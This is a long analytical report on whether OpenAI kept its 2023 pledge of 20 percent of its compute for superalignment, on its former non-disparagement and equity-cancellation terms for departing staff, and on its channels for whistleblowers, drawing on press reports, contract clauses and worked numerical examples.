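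Some evidence from the time also suggests that the team was meant to have the compute, or at least to decide how to use it. OpenAI opened the announcement by saying it was starting a new team and dedicating 20 percent of the compute secured to date "to this effort". In his recruiting post, Leike invited researchers to "join us in researching how to best spend this compute". One of the August 2024 commentators wrote that, as far as he knew, everyone had understood the pledge this way, including people at OpenAI and close to it.

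The same commentator first accused OpenAI of gaslighting. He later posted a clarification accepting that the compute was for superintelligence alignment and not strictly for the Superalignment team. He still argued that work on the training that finishes a product and near-term safety work should not count, and that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by denying the team compute without any plan for when it would come. His corrected version seems the most accurate account of the pledge's text.

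In the invented example, it matters a lot whether the pledge covers all safety work or only the problem it was made for. Suppose ordinary safety work on current products already takes 5 percent of OpenAI's compute every year. Over the four years it uses 5, 15, 45 and 135 units, or 200 in total. If that work counts, it is ten times the 20 units owed on a one-off stock, more than the 80 owed on the July 2023 capacity, and equal to the 200 owed on contracted capacity. OpenAI would have kept its promise on all three readings without giving any extra compute to the problem the promise was about. It would need to devote more compute to safety only if the pledge meant a fifth of all its compute.

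Safety work is also hard to separate from product work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces harmful answers and also makes the product more useful, and a company could count all of it as safety work. Dan Hendrycks, Richard Ren and others found in a 2024 meta-analysis that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined failed to measure progress on safety, and many in effect tracked how capable a model was. If specialists can't easily tell the two apart in published tests, a finance department sorting computing jobs will have at least as much difficulty, and an incentive to count product work as safety work.

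### The July 2027 deadline

Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI has until early July 2027, four years from the announcement, to provide the compute it promised. As of October 2026, nine months remain. Kwon's "multi-year period" has no end date, so it could mean two years or ten.

People on the Superalignment team did not know the schedule either. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not learn whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or something like 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the last. The first two possibilities match readings of the base in the table, since 20 percent of a 100-unit capacity every year totals 80 units over the four years and 5 percent totals 20.

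The back-loaded schedule is what makes the pledge so hard to check. If the company meets the smallest total, 20 units, by using one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, those 17 units are only 0.6 percent of its compute that year. Using all 20 in the first year would have taken a fifth of its compute. Each year of delay reduces the share needed to keep the promise. Until the last months, an outsider also can't tell whether the company plans to use the compute later or has forgotten the pledge.

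OpenAI's research plan gives some support to the idea that the compute was back-loaded. The team meant to use vast amounts of compute only once it had built its automated alignment researcher, so it would need most of its compute late. But OpenAI also aimed to solve the core technical problems within the same four years. To build the automated researcher at all, the team needed to test methods on large models early, and its members say they ran short of compute at that stage. "We are dedicating" is also an odd way to describe compute that would arrive in 2026.

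Nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken the literal terms of its pledge, if the pledge is read on the schedule most favourable to the company. Anyone judging today whether OpenAI is likely to keep the pledge has to look at what it did for the team in the first year.

### What the Superalignment team received

The main evidence is Kahn's *Fortune* story of May 2024, in which half a dozen sources all said the Superalignment team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They said the team received far less in the regular quarterly budget.

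The team could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. Kahn's sources said that senior people routinely turned these requests down. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

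In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. But according to one source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike is the only one of these witnesses who spoke on the record. After he resigned, he wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind," that it was "sometimes" struggling for compute, and that it was getting harder and harder to do crucial research. This confirms the shortage, but he gave no percentage, and "sometimes" is milder than what *Fortune* reported four days later.

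Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five of them backed Leike and said that access got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Without Sutskever, who never returned to work, the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its allocation. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning. OpenAI may have meant the pledge and let it lapse after a power struggle if the shortage began in November, but if it was there all along, the company never budgeted for the pledge.

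This evidence calls for caution because the sources were anonymous and Kahn does not cite a budget document or a number of chips. The sources may all have come from the same small group of colleagues, who had just lost their team and had reason to be angry. They also had reason to keep quiet, since they told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. They named executives and described a named process, so OpenAI could easily have denied their account, but it did not respond before publication. Ten weeks later it told the senators that the commitment covered the whole company, which answers the charge that the team went short but does not deny it.

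The story doesn't report how much compute the rest of OpenAI used for superintelligence alignment, which would also count under the 2023 wording. That amount would have had to be large to make up the difference. The team was OpenAI's main effort on the problem and included most of its previous alignment team, so no other group was obviously using a comparable amount. The commentator who corrected himself about who would receive the compute also wrote, without giving a source, that OpenAI had not withheld it in order to use it for other safety work.

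In the invented example, *Fortune*'s finding means that the team got much less than 20 units in its first year. Getting 3 units would be a clear failure if OpenAI had promised 20 percent a year, a smaller shortfall if it had promised 5 percent a year, and early delivery if its schedule began with 1 or 2 percent. Most of the staff whom the promise attracted would surely have understood it as 20 percent a year.

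The figure of "1 or 2 percent" for the team's compute comes from one source's hypothetical schedule in *Fortune*, and nobody claimed to have measured it. Newer reporting on OpenAI also needs careful reading. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman's trustworthiness by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which includes several accounts of people who thought that Altman put profit ahead of safety. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, judges it mostly fair, though inclined to make things look suspicious. To interpret any percentage from such interviews, a reader needs to know whether the source was dividing by the compute of July 2023 or by the company's current total. In year two of the example, 6 units would be 6 percent of the first and 2 percent of the second.

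### Looking for a share since 2024

OpenAI is not known to have published the share of its compute that goes to safety, under any of the definitions above. It has also not said what happened to the Superalignment team's allocation after it dissolved the team in May 2024. OpenAI says the pledge was never to one team, so dissolving that team did not end it.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to a federal jury in 2026, did not require either side to establish what fraction of the company's chips had gone to alignment research. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Witnesses testified under oath about how OpenAI had treated its safety teams, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

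Compute came up in the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher. She said the company had closed down the teams whose work she cared about, and that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work. Under cross-examination, Piedmont Exedra reported, she was asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that commercial products needed it. Companies in OpenAI's position usually defend themselves this way, arguing that they need commercial products to pay for chips, and chips to do safety research on advanced models. That may be right, and it explains why a company might give safety a small share of its compute, but it doesn't show how large the share was.

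She said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both the AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team, but press reports had said in May that the Superalignment team was already finished. Either the local report conflated the two events, or some of the Superalignment team's work continued under the old name for another few months. If it did, OpenAI may have kept a budget line for superalignment after May 2024, which would be worth asking for.

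### Why the 20 percent monitoring overhead is something else

Another 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on a blog post in which OpenAI described new safeguards after the July breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started running a monitoring system on its riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the system.

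The 20 percent monitoring overhead is added to only part of OpenAI's work, while the 2023 pledge was a fraction of a total. The overhead therefore does not show that the company now spends a fifth of its compute on safety. If a job takes 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for a sixth of the 120-unit total. To reach a fifth of all compute, monitoring would have to add 25 percent to every job in the company.

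The share of compute that is monitored matters even more. August 2026 falls in the fourth year of the invented example, when the company uses 2,700 units. If the riskiest work takes 300 of them, monitoring adds 60, about 2 percent of the new total. Monitoring everything would add 540, or roughly 17 percent. OpenAI gave the rate but not the share of its compute that the monitored work uses, so outsiders can't work out how much compute monitoring adds in total.

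Monitoring also has a different purpose. It helps OpenAI catch models that misbehave while it trains and uses them, whereas Superalignment research was supposed to find out how to build systems that don't misbehave when people can no longer check them. The two overlap a little, because the Superalignment team planned to automate the search for problematic behaviour, and that research could produce a better monitor. But running the monitor every day on every risky job is an operating cost.

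On Kwon's wording, though, OpenAI could probably count the monitoring, which is a "safety effort" somewhere in the company and falls within a "multi-year period". In the example, the 60 units of monitoring are three times the 20 units that the pledge requires on the smallest base, so one year of monitoring would fulfil the whole pledge. There is no sign that OpenAI has claimed this, but the example shows why who receives the compute matters as much as the percentage.

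The same post describes computing work that is hard to classify. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. In the meantime it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. If the company trains a model partly to test its safeguards, and also learns from it how to build the next product, someone has to decide how much of that computing counts as safety work. The pause itself doesn't count as spending on safety, however much it delayed the company's work.

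### The records an auditor would need

An auditor with access to OpenAI's books could probably determine within weeks whether the company kept the pledge. OpenAI rations compute by quarterly budget and has to write those budgets down, so most of the information missing from the public record must exist in some form.

| Record | What an auditor could establish with it |
|---|---|
| List of chips, cloud capacity and supply contracts on 5 July 2023, with delivery dates | The base, and whether "secured" included future deliveries |
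| Drafts, approvals and internal messages about the 2023 announcement | Whether OpenAI "always intended" to cover all safety work, and whether anyone had calculated the 20 percent |
| Compute budgets by team for every quarter from July 2023 | What OpenAI allocated to the Superalignment team and to the groups that took over its work |
| Usage logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips | Whether teams used what they had on paper |
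| Flex requests and decisions, for all research teams | Whether executives refused the Superalignment team more often than others |
| List of projects that OpenAI counts as safety, with the date when it classified each one | Whether the company relabelled older work after the senators asked |
| Monitoring costs, in a separate account | How much of any safety total is the overhead on risky jobs |

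Judging the flex decisions would require comparing them with how OpenAI handled other teams' requests. Compute was scarce throughout the industry in 2023 and 2024. The refusals that *Fortune* described would look like ordinary rationing if OpenAI turned down most requests from most teams, but like a choice to favor product teams if those teams usually got what they asked for.

The auditor would also have to convert between generations of chips. A 2026 chip does far more work in an hour than a 2023 chip, so counting chip-hours would understate recent compute use. Counting the arithmetic operations the chips can perform, the usual measure for training runs, avoids most of this problem. The auditor would have to apply the same measure to the July 2023 base and to later use, and choose it before seeing the totals, because someone who chose it afterwards could influence the result.

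Allocated compute is easier to overstate than compute used, because a manager can assign chips to a safety team on a spreadsheet and let another team run its jobs on them. Usage logs would show this. They would also show if a safety team had chips but too few people to use them, which could well have happened after so many of the researchers left in 2024.

OpenAI has a reasonable objection to publishing most of these records, since its rivals would like to know how many chips it has and when the next ones arrive. It could instead publish the compute it has spent on superintelligence alignment since July 2023 as a share of the July 2023 base, and the same ratio for all safety work, with monitoring shown separately. Neither ratio would reveal the size of the base. An outside auditor could confirm them under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could publish them every quarter until the four-year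 period ends in July 2027.

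## Checking the end of non-disparagement terms and threats to equity

OpenAI keeps its compute budgets private, so outsiders can check very little about the 20 percent pledge. They can check more of what it promised departing staff, because in May 2024 Vox obtained hundreds of pages of the company's exit and equity documents and published the most important ones. Anyone can compare the old contracts with what Altman and Kwon later offered to give up.

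### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity held through a company called Aestas. Each grant vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. Vox noted that employees in Silicon Valley tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already received, and assume that a company can't take it back, just as it can't take back salary.

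Section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required anyone who left to sign a general release of claims within 60 days or lose all their equity units. The clause let OpenAI decide the "form and substance" of the release, but a new recruit who read it would have expected only to give up the right to sue over past events, as people who sign a general release ordinarily do.

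The process ran like this:

1. The employee resigned, and their units stopped vesting on the last day of work.
2. OpenAI sent a letter confirming the end date and repeating the 60-day condition. Kwon, then general counsel, signed it, as did Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people.
3. OpenAI sent a General Release, which became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.
4. An employee who signed kept their vested units. One who let the 60 days pass without signing lost them, at least on paper.

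In the release (OpenAI, 2024), the employee gave up a long list of legal claims, including claims for retaliation. In paragraph 14 they also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date and also covered statements about the company's officers, directors and equity holders. It did not apply to rights that employees cannot waive under labour law, or to compliance with the law or a court order. In return, OpenAI offered only the equity the employee had already earned, and it did not promise to avoid disparaging the employee.

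Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" from everyone but their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity under paragraph 11, along with its legal costs.

Vox called this a lifetime ban on criticism and, in the passage Willison quotes, said that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. The published text is slightly narrower. It keeps the agreement's terms confidential, but not its existence, and its ban on criticism depends on how the person spoke. However, Vox had seen several versions, and these distinctions would not have reassured someone with millions of dollars at stake.

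OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and was told that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Under the equity agreement, OpenAI could have left the release open for most of the 60 days, which would have given people time to find a lawyer.

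### Cancellation and exclusion

OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of someone who refused, or let the person keep it but bar them from selling.

Under section 7.5(c), the units of a person who didn't sign "shall be cancelled", so cancellation was the default and required no decision by OpenAI. If the company never cancelled anyone's vested equity, as Altman and Kwon say, it must have chosen not to apply the clause each time somebody refused to sign. Section 7.5(d) also let OpenAI cancel units after removing a holder on certain grounds, including that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company. A hostile lawyer could have tried to apply that phrase to a prominent critic.

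When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead warned in new papers that people who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Section 7.9 gave OpenAI this power by letting the manager of Aestas, an OpenAI company for which Altman signed, decide who could take part in a sale. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) found that under the exit papers, a former employee also had to be in compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI" to join a sale.

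Lawyers disagreed about how unusual these terms were, though they were mostly discussing different clauses. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was playing hardball over resales of its equity but was far from the only private company to do so. If both are right, the threat to cancel equity was more unusual than the control over sales, which may be why OpenAI was slower to give up that control.

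### What OpenAI gave up, and when

OpenAI withdrew the terms in stages over about ten weeks.

| Date in 2024 | Statement | What OpenAI gave up | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Altman's post on X | Cancelling vested equity when people refuse to sign | The duties of people who had signed, and access to sales |
| 22–23 May | Press statement and message to former staff | Non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms | Mutual agreements, and access to sales |
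| June | Internal document on equity | Lower sales limits for former staff, exclusion of people at competitors, and forced redemption | Its choice of who takes part |
| July | New notice to current and former staff, and the July reply | Nothing further that is known | Mutual agreements, and access to sales |

Altman wrote on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature three times on one page of the 2023 equity agreement. He could have signed the long agreement without reading section 7, so the signatures do not prove that he knew. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the exit letter he signed is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay "is on me". Kwon also later assured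 the senators that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's equity.

OpenAI's message to former staff on 23 May did more for them than Altman's apology. According to CNBC, which saw the message, OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also wrote that it would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they might have agreed to. This protected people who had signed and stayed silent, as well as those who had refused.

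The July notice is harder to assess. Kwon told the senators that the May and July messages both confirmed that OpenAI would not cancel vested equity, whatever agreements people had or had not signed, and that the company had updated its documents. By that description, the July notice seems to repeat the May promise. Anything new would be in the text of the notice, which Warren and Trahan asked to see.

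OpenAI did not give up the confidentiality terms in any of these reported statements. Under paragraph 12 of the release, proprietary information includes strategies, staffing, operational procedures and "philosophies". A former safety researcher may now be free to call OpenAI careless but still be unable to reveal how few people tested a model. Such terms may also block reports to regulators, the subject of a separate complaint by whistleblowers.

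### The exception for mutual agreements

OpenAI released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and Kwon kept that exception in the July reply.

The General Release that Vox published is one-sided, so a person who signed only that version should be free to speak. The exception applies to people who got different terms, probably by negotiating them. It is unclear how many there are. On 23 May, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That could mean anywhere from 51 to 99 percent of them.

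There is a reasonable case for the exception. If a mutual agreement ended, OpenAI could criticise the former employee too, perhaps to a future employer. Ending a contract that both sides bargained for is also different from dropping one that the company imposed with a seven-day deadline.

But OpenAI could have protected those people without keeping them quiet. It could have released them from their obligations while staying bound by its own, or let each person choose whether to keep the agreement. Senior people are the most likely to have had the lawyers and bargaining power to get mutual terms, and also the most likely to know how the company made its decisions on safety. There may be few of them, but their silence could matter more than that of a much larger group of junior staff.

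OpenAI could also widen the exception for mutual agreements. It said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork", which does not include negotiated settlements. In a future agreement, it could promise only that two or three executives would not criticise the departing employee, and still call the agreement mutual. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. A promise not to enforce any lifelong ban on criticism would have ruled it out.

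The exception for mutual agreements appears in OpenAI's statement to the press but not in CNBC's account of the message to former staff. An unqualified written promise might release people with mutual agreements too, so those who received the message may want to check its exact wording.

### Why "not cancelled" differs from "free to sell"

When the senators asked about tender offers, Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. This did not fully answer the question, because OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded and people who keep them may not be able to sell them.

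Under section 7.2, holders of OpenAI units could not transfer any part of their interest, even indirectly, without the company's consent. The units were not traded on a stock exchange, and OpenAI warned holders on the first page of the equity agreement that it might never make a profit. In practice, holders could turn their units into money only through a sale that OpenAI organised or approved.

In this invented example, a former researcher has vested units worth $5 million at the price buyers are offering. She has criticised OpenAI in public and wants to buy a house. The table uses real limits that CNBC reported from earlier sales, when former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million.

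| What OpenAI does | Units she keeps | Cash she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels her units | None | None |
| Cancels nothing, but leaves her out of the sale | $5 million | None |
| Lets her sell up to the old limit for former staff | $3 million | $2 million |
| Lets her sell up to the limit for current staff | None | $5 million |

Kwon's answer rules out only the outcome in the top row. OpenAI could leave her out of the sale without breaking its promise, and she would still have no money for the house. Even an unspoken threat could lead her to stop criticising the company before the next sale.

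Her units do not become worthless if she is left out. OpenAI was worth just over $80 billion in mid-2024 and $852 billion at its 2026 sale, so people who had to wait may have done very well. But nobody could count on that in 2024, and keeping most of your savings in one private company is a large risk.

OpenAI could also have avoided keeping the promise by forcing former employees to sell their units. Section 7.8 let it buy them out at any time for the units' "Fair Market Value". Because it would have paid for the units, it could say that it had not cancelled them. Former employees told CNBC that at each grant they had sent the US tax authority a form valuing the units at $0, and they worried that OpenAI could use that figure to buy them out. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

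### The answer OpenAI already had

OpenAI changed its rules on stock sales about five weeks before the senators' letter, sharing a new document with equity holders in mid-June 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and that people who had gone to competitors could join the official sales. OpenAI would also stop enforcing forced redemption at fair market value.

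People at competitors had previously sold in separate, direct transactions. OpenAI's reason for this was plausible. It said the law required it to give all sellers in a tender offer the same information, which in past rounds had included detailed finances and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. Few companies would want to send that to a rival's staff. By June, OpenAI had decided to accept the risk.

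Kwon left all this out of the July reply, perhaps because OpenAI didn't want to put on record a policy it might change. The June document, as CNBC described it, didn't fully answer the senators' question about people who speak out. OpenAI gave former employees equal limits, but there is no report that it gave up its power under section 7.9 to choose who could sell, or that it promised not to use that power against critics, a promise Vox had asked for in May.

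On 10 June, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price in the past, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed on leaving, and that the company did not expect this to change. However, former staff had complained about lower limits on how much they could sell, having to sell months after current staff, and the threat of exclusion, not about the price. OpenAI also decided who was "eligible". In late May, a former employee had asked the company whether it would exclude anyone from a sale "under any circumstances". He had not received an answer when CNBC published its story.

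Under the June rules, current staff still sell first when holders offer more units than buyers want. Suppose buyers want $100 million of units, current staff offer $90 million and former staff offer $40 million. Former staff can then sell only $10 million between them. If they split that in proportion to what they offered, the researcher offering $5 million could sell $1.25 million, compared with about $3.8 million if OpenAI had cut everyone's sales by the same percentage. If current staff offered $100 million or more, she could sell nothing, even if nobody had singled her out.

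### Sales since 2024

A later sale gives some evidence that OpenAI followed the June rules. In December 2024 SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of staff equity. According to a source cited by Fortune (2024), each participant could sell up to $10 million, and current employees had preference if the sale was oversubscribed. Holders also had to have received their equity more than two years earlier. Fortune noted that the rules might let three leaders of Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sell any OpenAI equity they owned. If OpenAI was willing to let them sell, that would suggest it had stopped penalising people for working at a rival. This is weaker evidence of how it treats critics, since many people join rivals without criticising their old employer.

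The sales then became much larger. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that current and former employees were preparing another sale. In that sale, in October 2025, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of equity, according to HODL FM (2026), a financial news site relaying the *Wall Street Journal*. More than 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. In 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of units from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cited Bloomberg.

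These reports confirm that former employees were among the sellers. They do not separate former staff from current staff, so they can't show whether the two groups sold on equal terms. Even if a few hundred sellers were satisfied, someone could still have been left out. In the 2026 sale OpenAI was both organiser and buyer, so even fewer outsiders could notice unequal treatment.

OpenAI also removed a difference in how current and former employees could donate equity to charity. Its donation rounds, which bring tax benefits, had been open only to current employees, and the June document didn't settle whether former employees could take part. The company extended the right to them after years of complaints, according to Field's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

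A stock market listing would change former employees' ability to sell their shares more than any of these rules. Once the shares trade publicly, former employees would no longer need an invitation from OpenAI to sell, except perhaps during an initial period when insiders may not sell. Until a listing, OpenAI decides how far to limit its own control over sales.

### Former staff who have spoken out

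Some former employees have criticised OpenAI openly since it released former staff from their non-disparagement terms. A few wrote in August 2024 that the company had demanded they sign away their right to criticise it, under threat of losing millions of dollars in equity. Paragraph 10 of the old release barred people who had signed it from describing its terms like that. In April 2025, nine former employees joined more than 20 other people in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's planned restructuring, Goldman (2025) reported. They warned that the plan would endanger the company's founding mission, which OpenAI could plausibly have called disparaging under paragraph 14.

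This evidence is useful but limited. It is unclear which of the nine had signed the old release, whether any still held units, and whether any sold in October 2025, six months after they signed the open letter. The last question would most directly test whether critics can sell, and any of the nine could answer it. The evidence also does not cover people who stayed silent because they feared exclusion.

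Court testimony is a weaker test, because even the old release allowed people to comply with a court order. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified in federal court in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. She had also left OpenAI after it said it had removed the clauses from its standard papers.

Enforcement might never become public. Paragraph 20 of the old release sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, although either side could ask a court for an urgent order. A company can also enforce a clause with a lawyer's letter, and most people who receive one will stop talking without telling a reporter why. So a lack of lawsuits would be only modest evidence that OpenAI has kept its word.

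### What rests on documents and what rests on OpenAI's word

The promises vary a good deal in how much independent support they have.

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2024, vested equity depended on signing a release | Signed documents published by Vox | Confirmed |
| OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their units or enforce the old terms | CNBC saw the message | Confirmed |
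| OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity | Statements by Altman, Kwon and spokespeople | OpenAI's word |
| Its standard exit papers no longer contain non-disparagement terms | OpenAI's statements | OpenAI's word |
| Former staff have the same sales limit as current staff | Internal document seen by CNBC, and *Fortune*'s source on one later sale | Confirmed as a policy, partly confirmed in practice |
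| OpenAI will not exclude critics from sales | A spokesperson's remark about past sales | OpenAI's word, and not a firm promise |

OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's equity is more credible than most unsupported corporate statements. Former employees can look up their units in an online account, and anyone who found them gone would have had good reason to tell a reporter in May 2024. Vox and CNBC both spoke to angry former staff that spring, but neither reported a cancellation or identified anyone whom OpenAI had shut out of a sale for refusing to sign. The threats are well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI carried them out.

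The claim about new exit papers is easier to test, because one copy of the current agreement would be enough. In August 2024, Grassley asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive provisions and, if so, requested the updated versions. It is unclear whether he received them. A reader should check the new text for a non-disparagement clause that has become mutual, secrecy terms like those in paragraph 10, and any link between signing and access to share sales. The equity agreement needs the same check, because OpenAI could drop every restriction from its exit papers and still use section 7.9 to choose who can sell shares.

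## Checking the ways for staff to raise concerns

When OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, most of its former employees became free to criticise it in public. US law protects reports to regulators much more strongly than public criticism.

The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, so a private employer can usually dismiss someone for criticising it. But whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff who report suspected violations to the authorities. Suppose an OpenAI researcher believed in 2024 that the company had cut short the safety tests on a new model. OpenAI could probably have fired her for saying so on X. Federal law would have protected her if she had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments, that OpenAI had misled investors about the tests. But if she had complained only that the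 tests were too short, she might have had no protection, because no law set their length.

### The complaint to the SEC

The SEC's rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule, and so does threatening to enforce one. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality form, though it knew of no one the form had stopped from contacting the agency. OpenAI therefore can't answer a complaint under this rule just by showing that it never enforced its contracts.

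The complaint of July 2024 came from "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, ABC News reported. Their letter to the SEC's chair alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law in four ways, which Warren and Trahan quoted in August:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
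- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Staff gave up the payments that Congress intended as an incentive for whistleblowers.

The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties in its larger cases, and the money can make up for a lost career. An employee who has signed away the right to that money has less reason to come forward.

The exit papers that Vox published support part of the complaint. People who signed the General Release could discuss its terms with only a few others, and regulators were not among them. The release also banned disparagement, and the exceptions to that ban do not clearly cover a voluntary tip to the SEC. The main public evidence for the allegations about consent and waived payments is the whistleblowers' own letter.

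OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company had made "important changes to our departure process" to remove non-disparagement terms, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). This addressed one of the four allegations. The whistleblowers had told the SEC that enforcement was critical even if OpenAI was already reforming its contracts, because AI companies would otherwise continue to signal to staff that they must keep a "code of silence". Shah's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* quotes their request that the commissioners "immediately approve an investigation into OpenAI's prior NDAs".

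More than two years later, no outcome of the complaint has become public. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without announcing it, so its silence doesn't mean it rejected the complaint. No authority is known to have decided whether OpenAI's old contracts were legal.

### What the July reply offered

Besides citing the handbook's ban on retaliation, Kwon told the senators that staff could raise concerns with any government agency or use the Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous reports about AI safety and breaches of law or company policy.

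OpenAI did not create its anonymous "integrity hotline" in response to the senators. It had already told reporters about the line on 4 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Kwon dated the line to March 2024, but OpenAI's website now gives April. The difference may only reflect the time between setting up the line and telling staff about it.

Kwon did not say who read the reports, whether former employees could use the line, or how many people had used it. He also did not say what would happen if the handbook and a contract conflicted. If the handbook let an employee go to any agency but her contract required the company's consent before she spoke to federal authorities, she would have needed a lawyer to find out which applied.

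### The "right to warn" letter as a checklist

Eight weeks before Kwon's reply, staff had set out what they wanted from such a channel. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, reproduces the letter, in which they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

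1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
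4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The principle on confidential information was the contentious one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that leaks from leading AI developers could themselves be dangerous. He also thought the principle would damage the trust that had let staff discuss catastrophic risks openly for years. The signatories had partly met this objection by accepting that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. A company could therefore make public leaks much harder to justify by setting up a good anonymous process.

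The principles suggest four questions about any company's arrangements. Who receives a report, and could that person be responsible for the problem? Can staff stay anonymous? Can they go to somebody outside the company? What protects them from retaliation? A fifth question, whether the company publishes its policy, is not in the letter, but outsiders cannot check the other answers without the text.

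OpenAI's July reply is only moderately satisfactory. OpenAI offered staff anonymity, a route to government agencies and a ban on retaliation. But it did not publish the handbook, say who received reports, or offer an independent organisation of the sort the signatories wanted.

### What Grassley, Warren and Trahan asked

Grassley's three questions of 1 August closely followed the SEC complaint. He wanted OpenAI to count its employees' requests to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and to say which authority each request involved and whether the company had given permission. Even an anonymized list of refusals would have been strong evidence that employees needed OpenAI's consent, as the whistleblowers alleged. He signed as the senior Republican on the budget committee, which was not investigating OpenAI.

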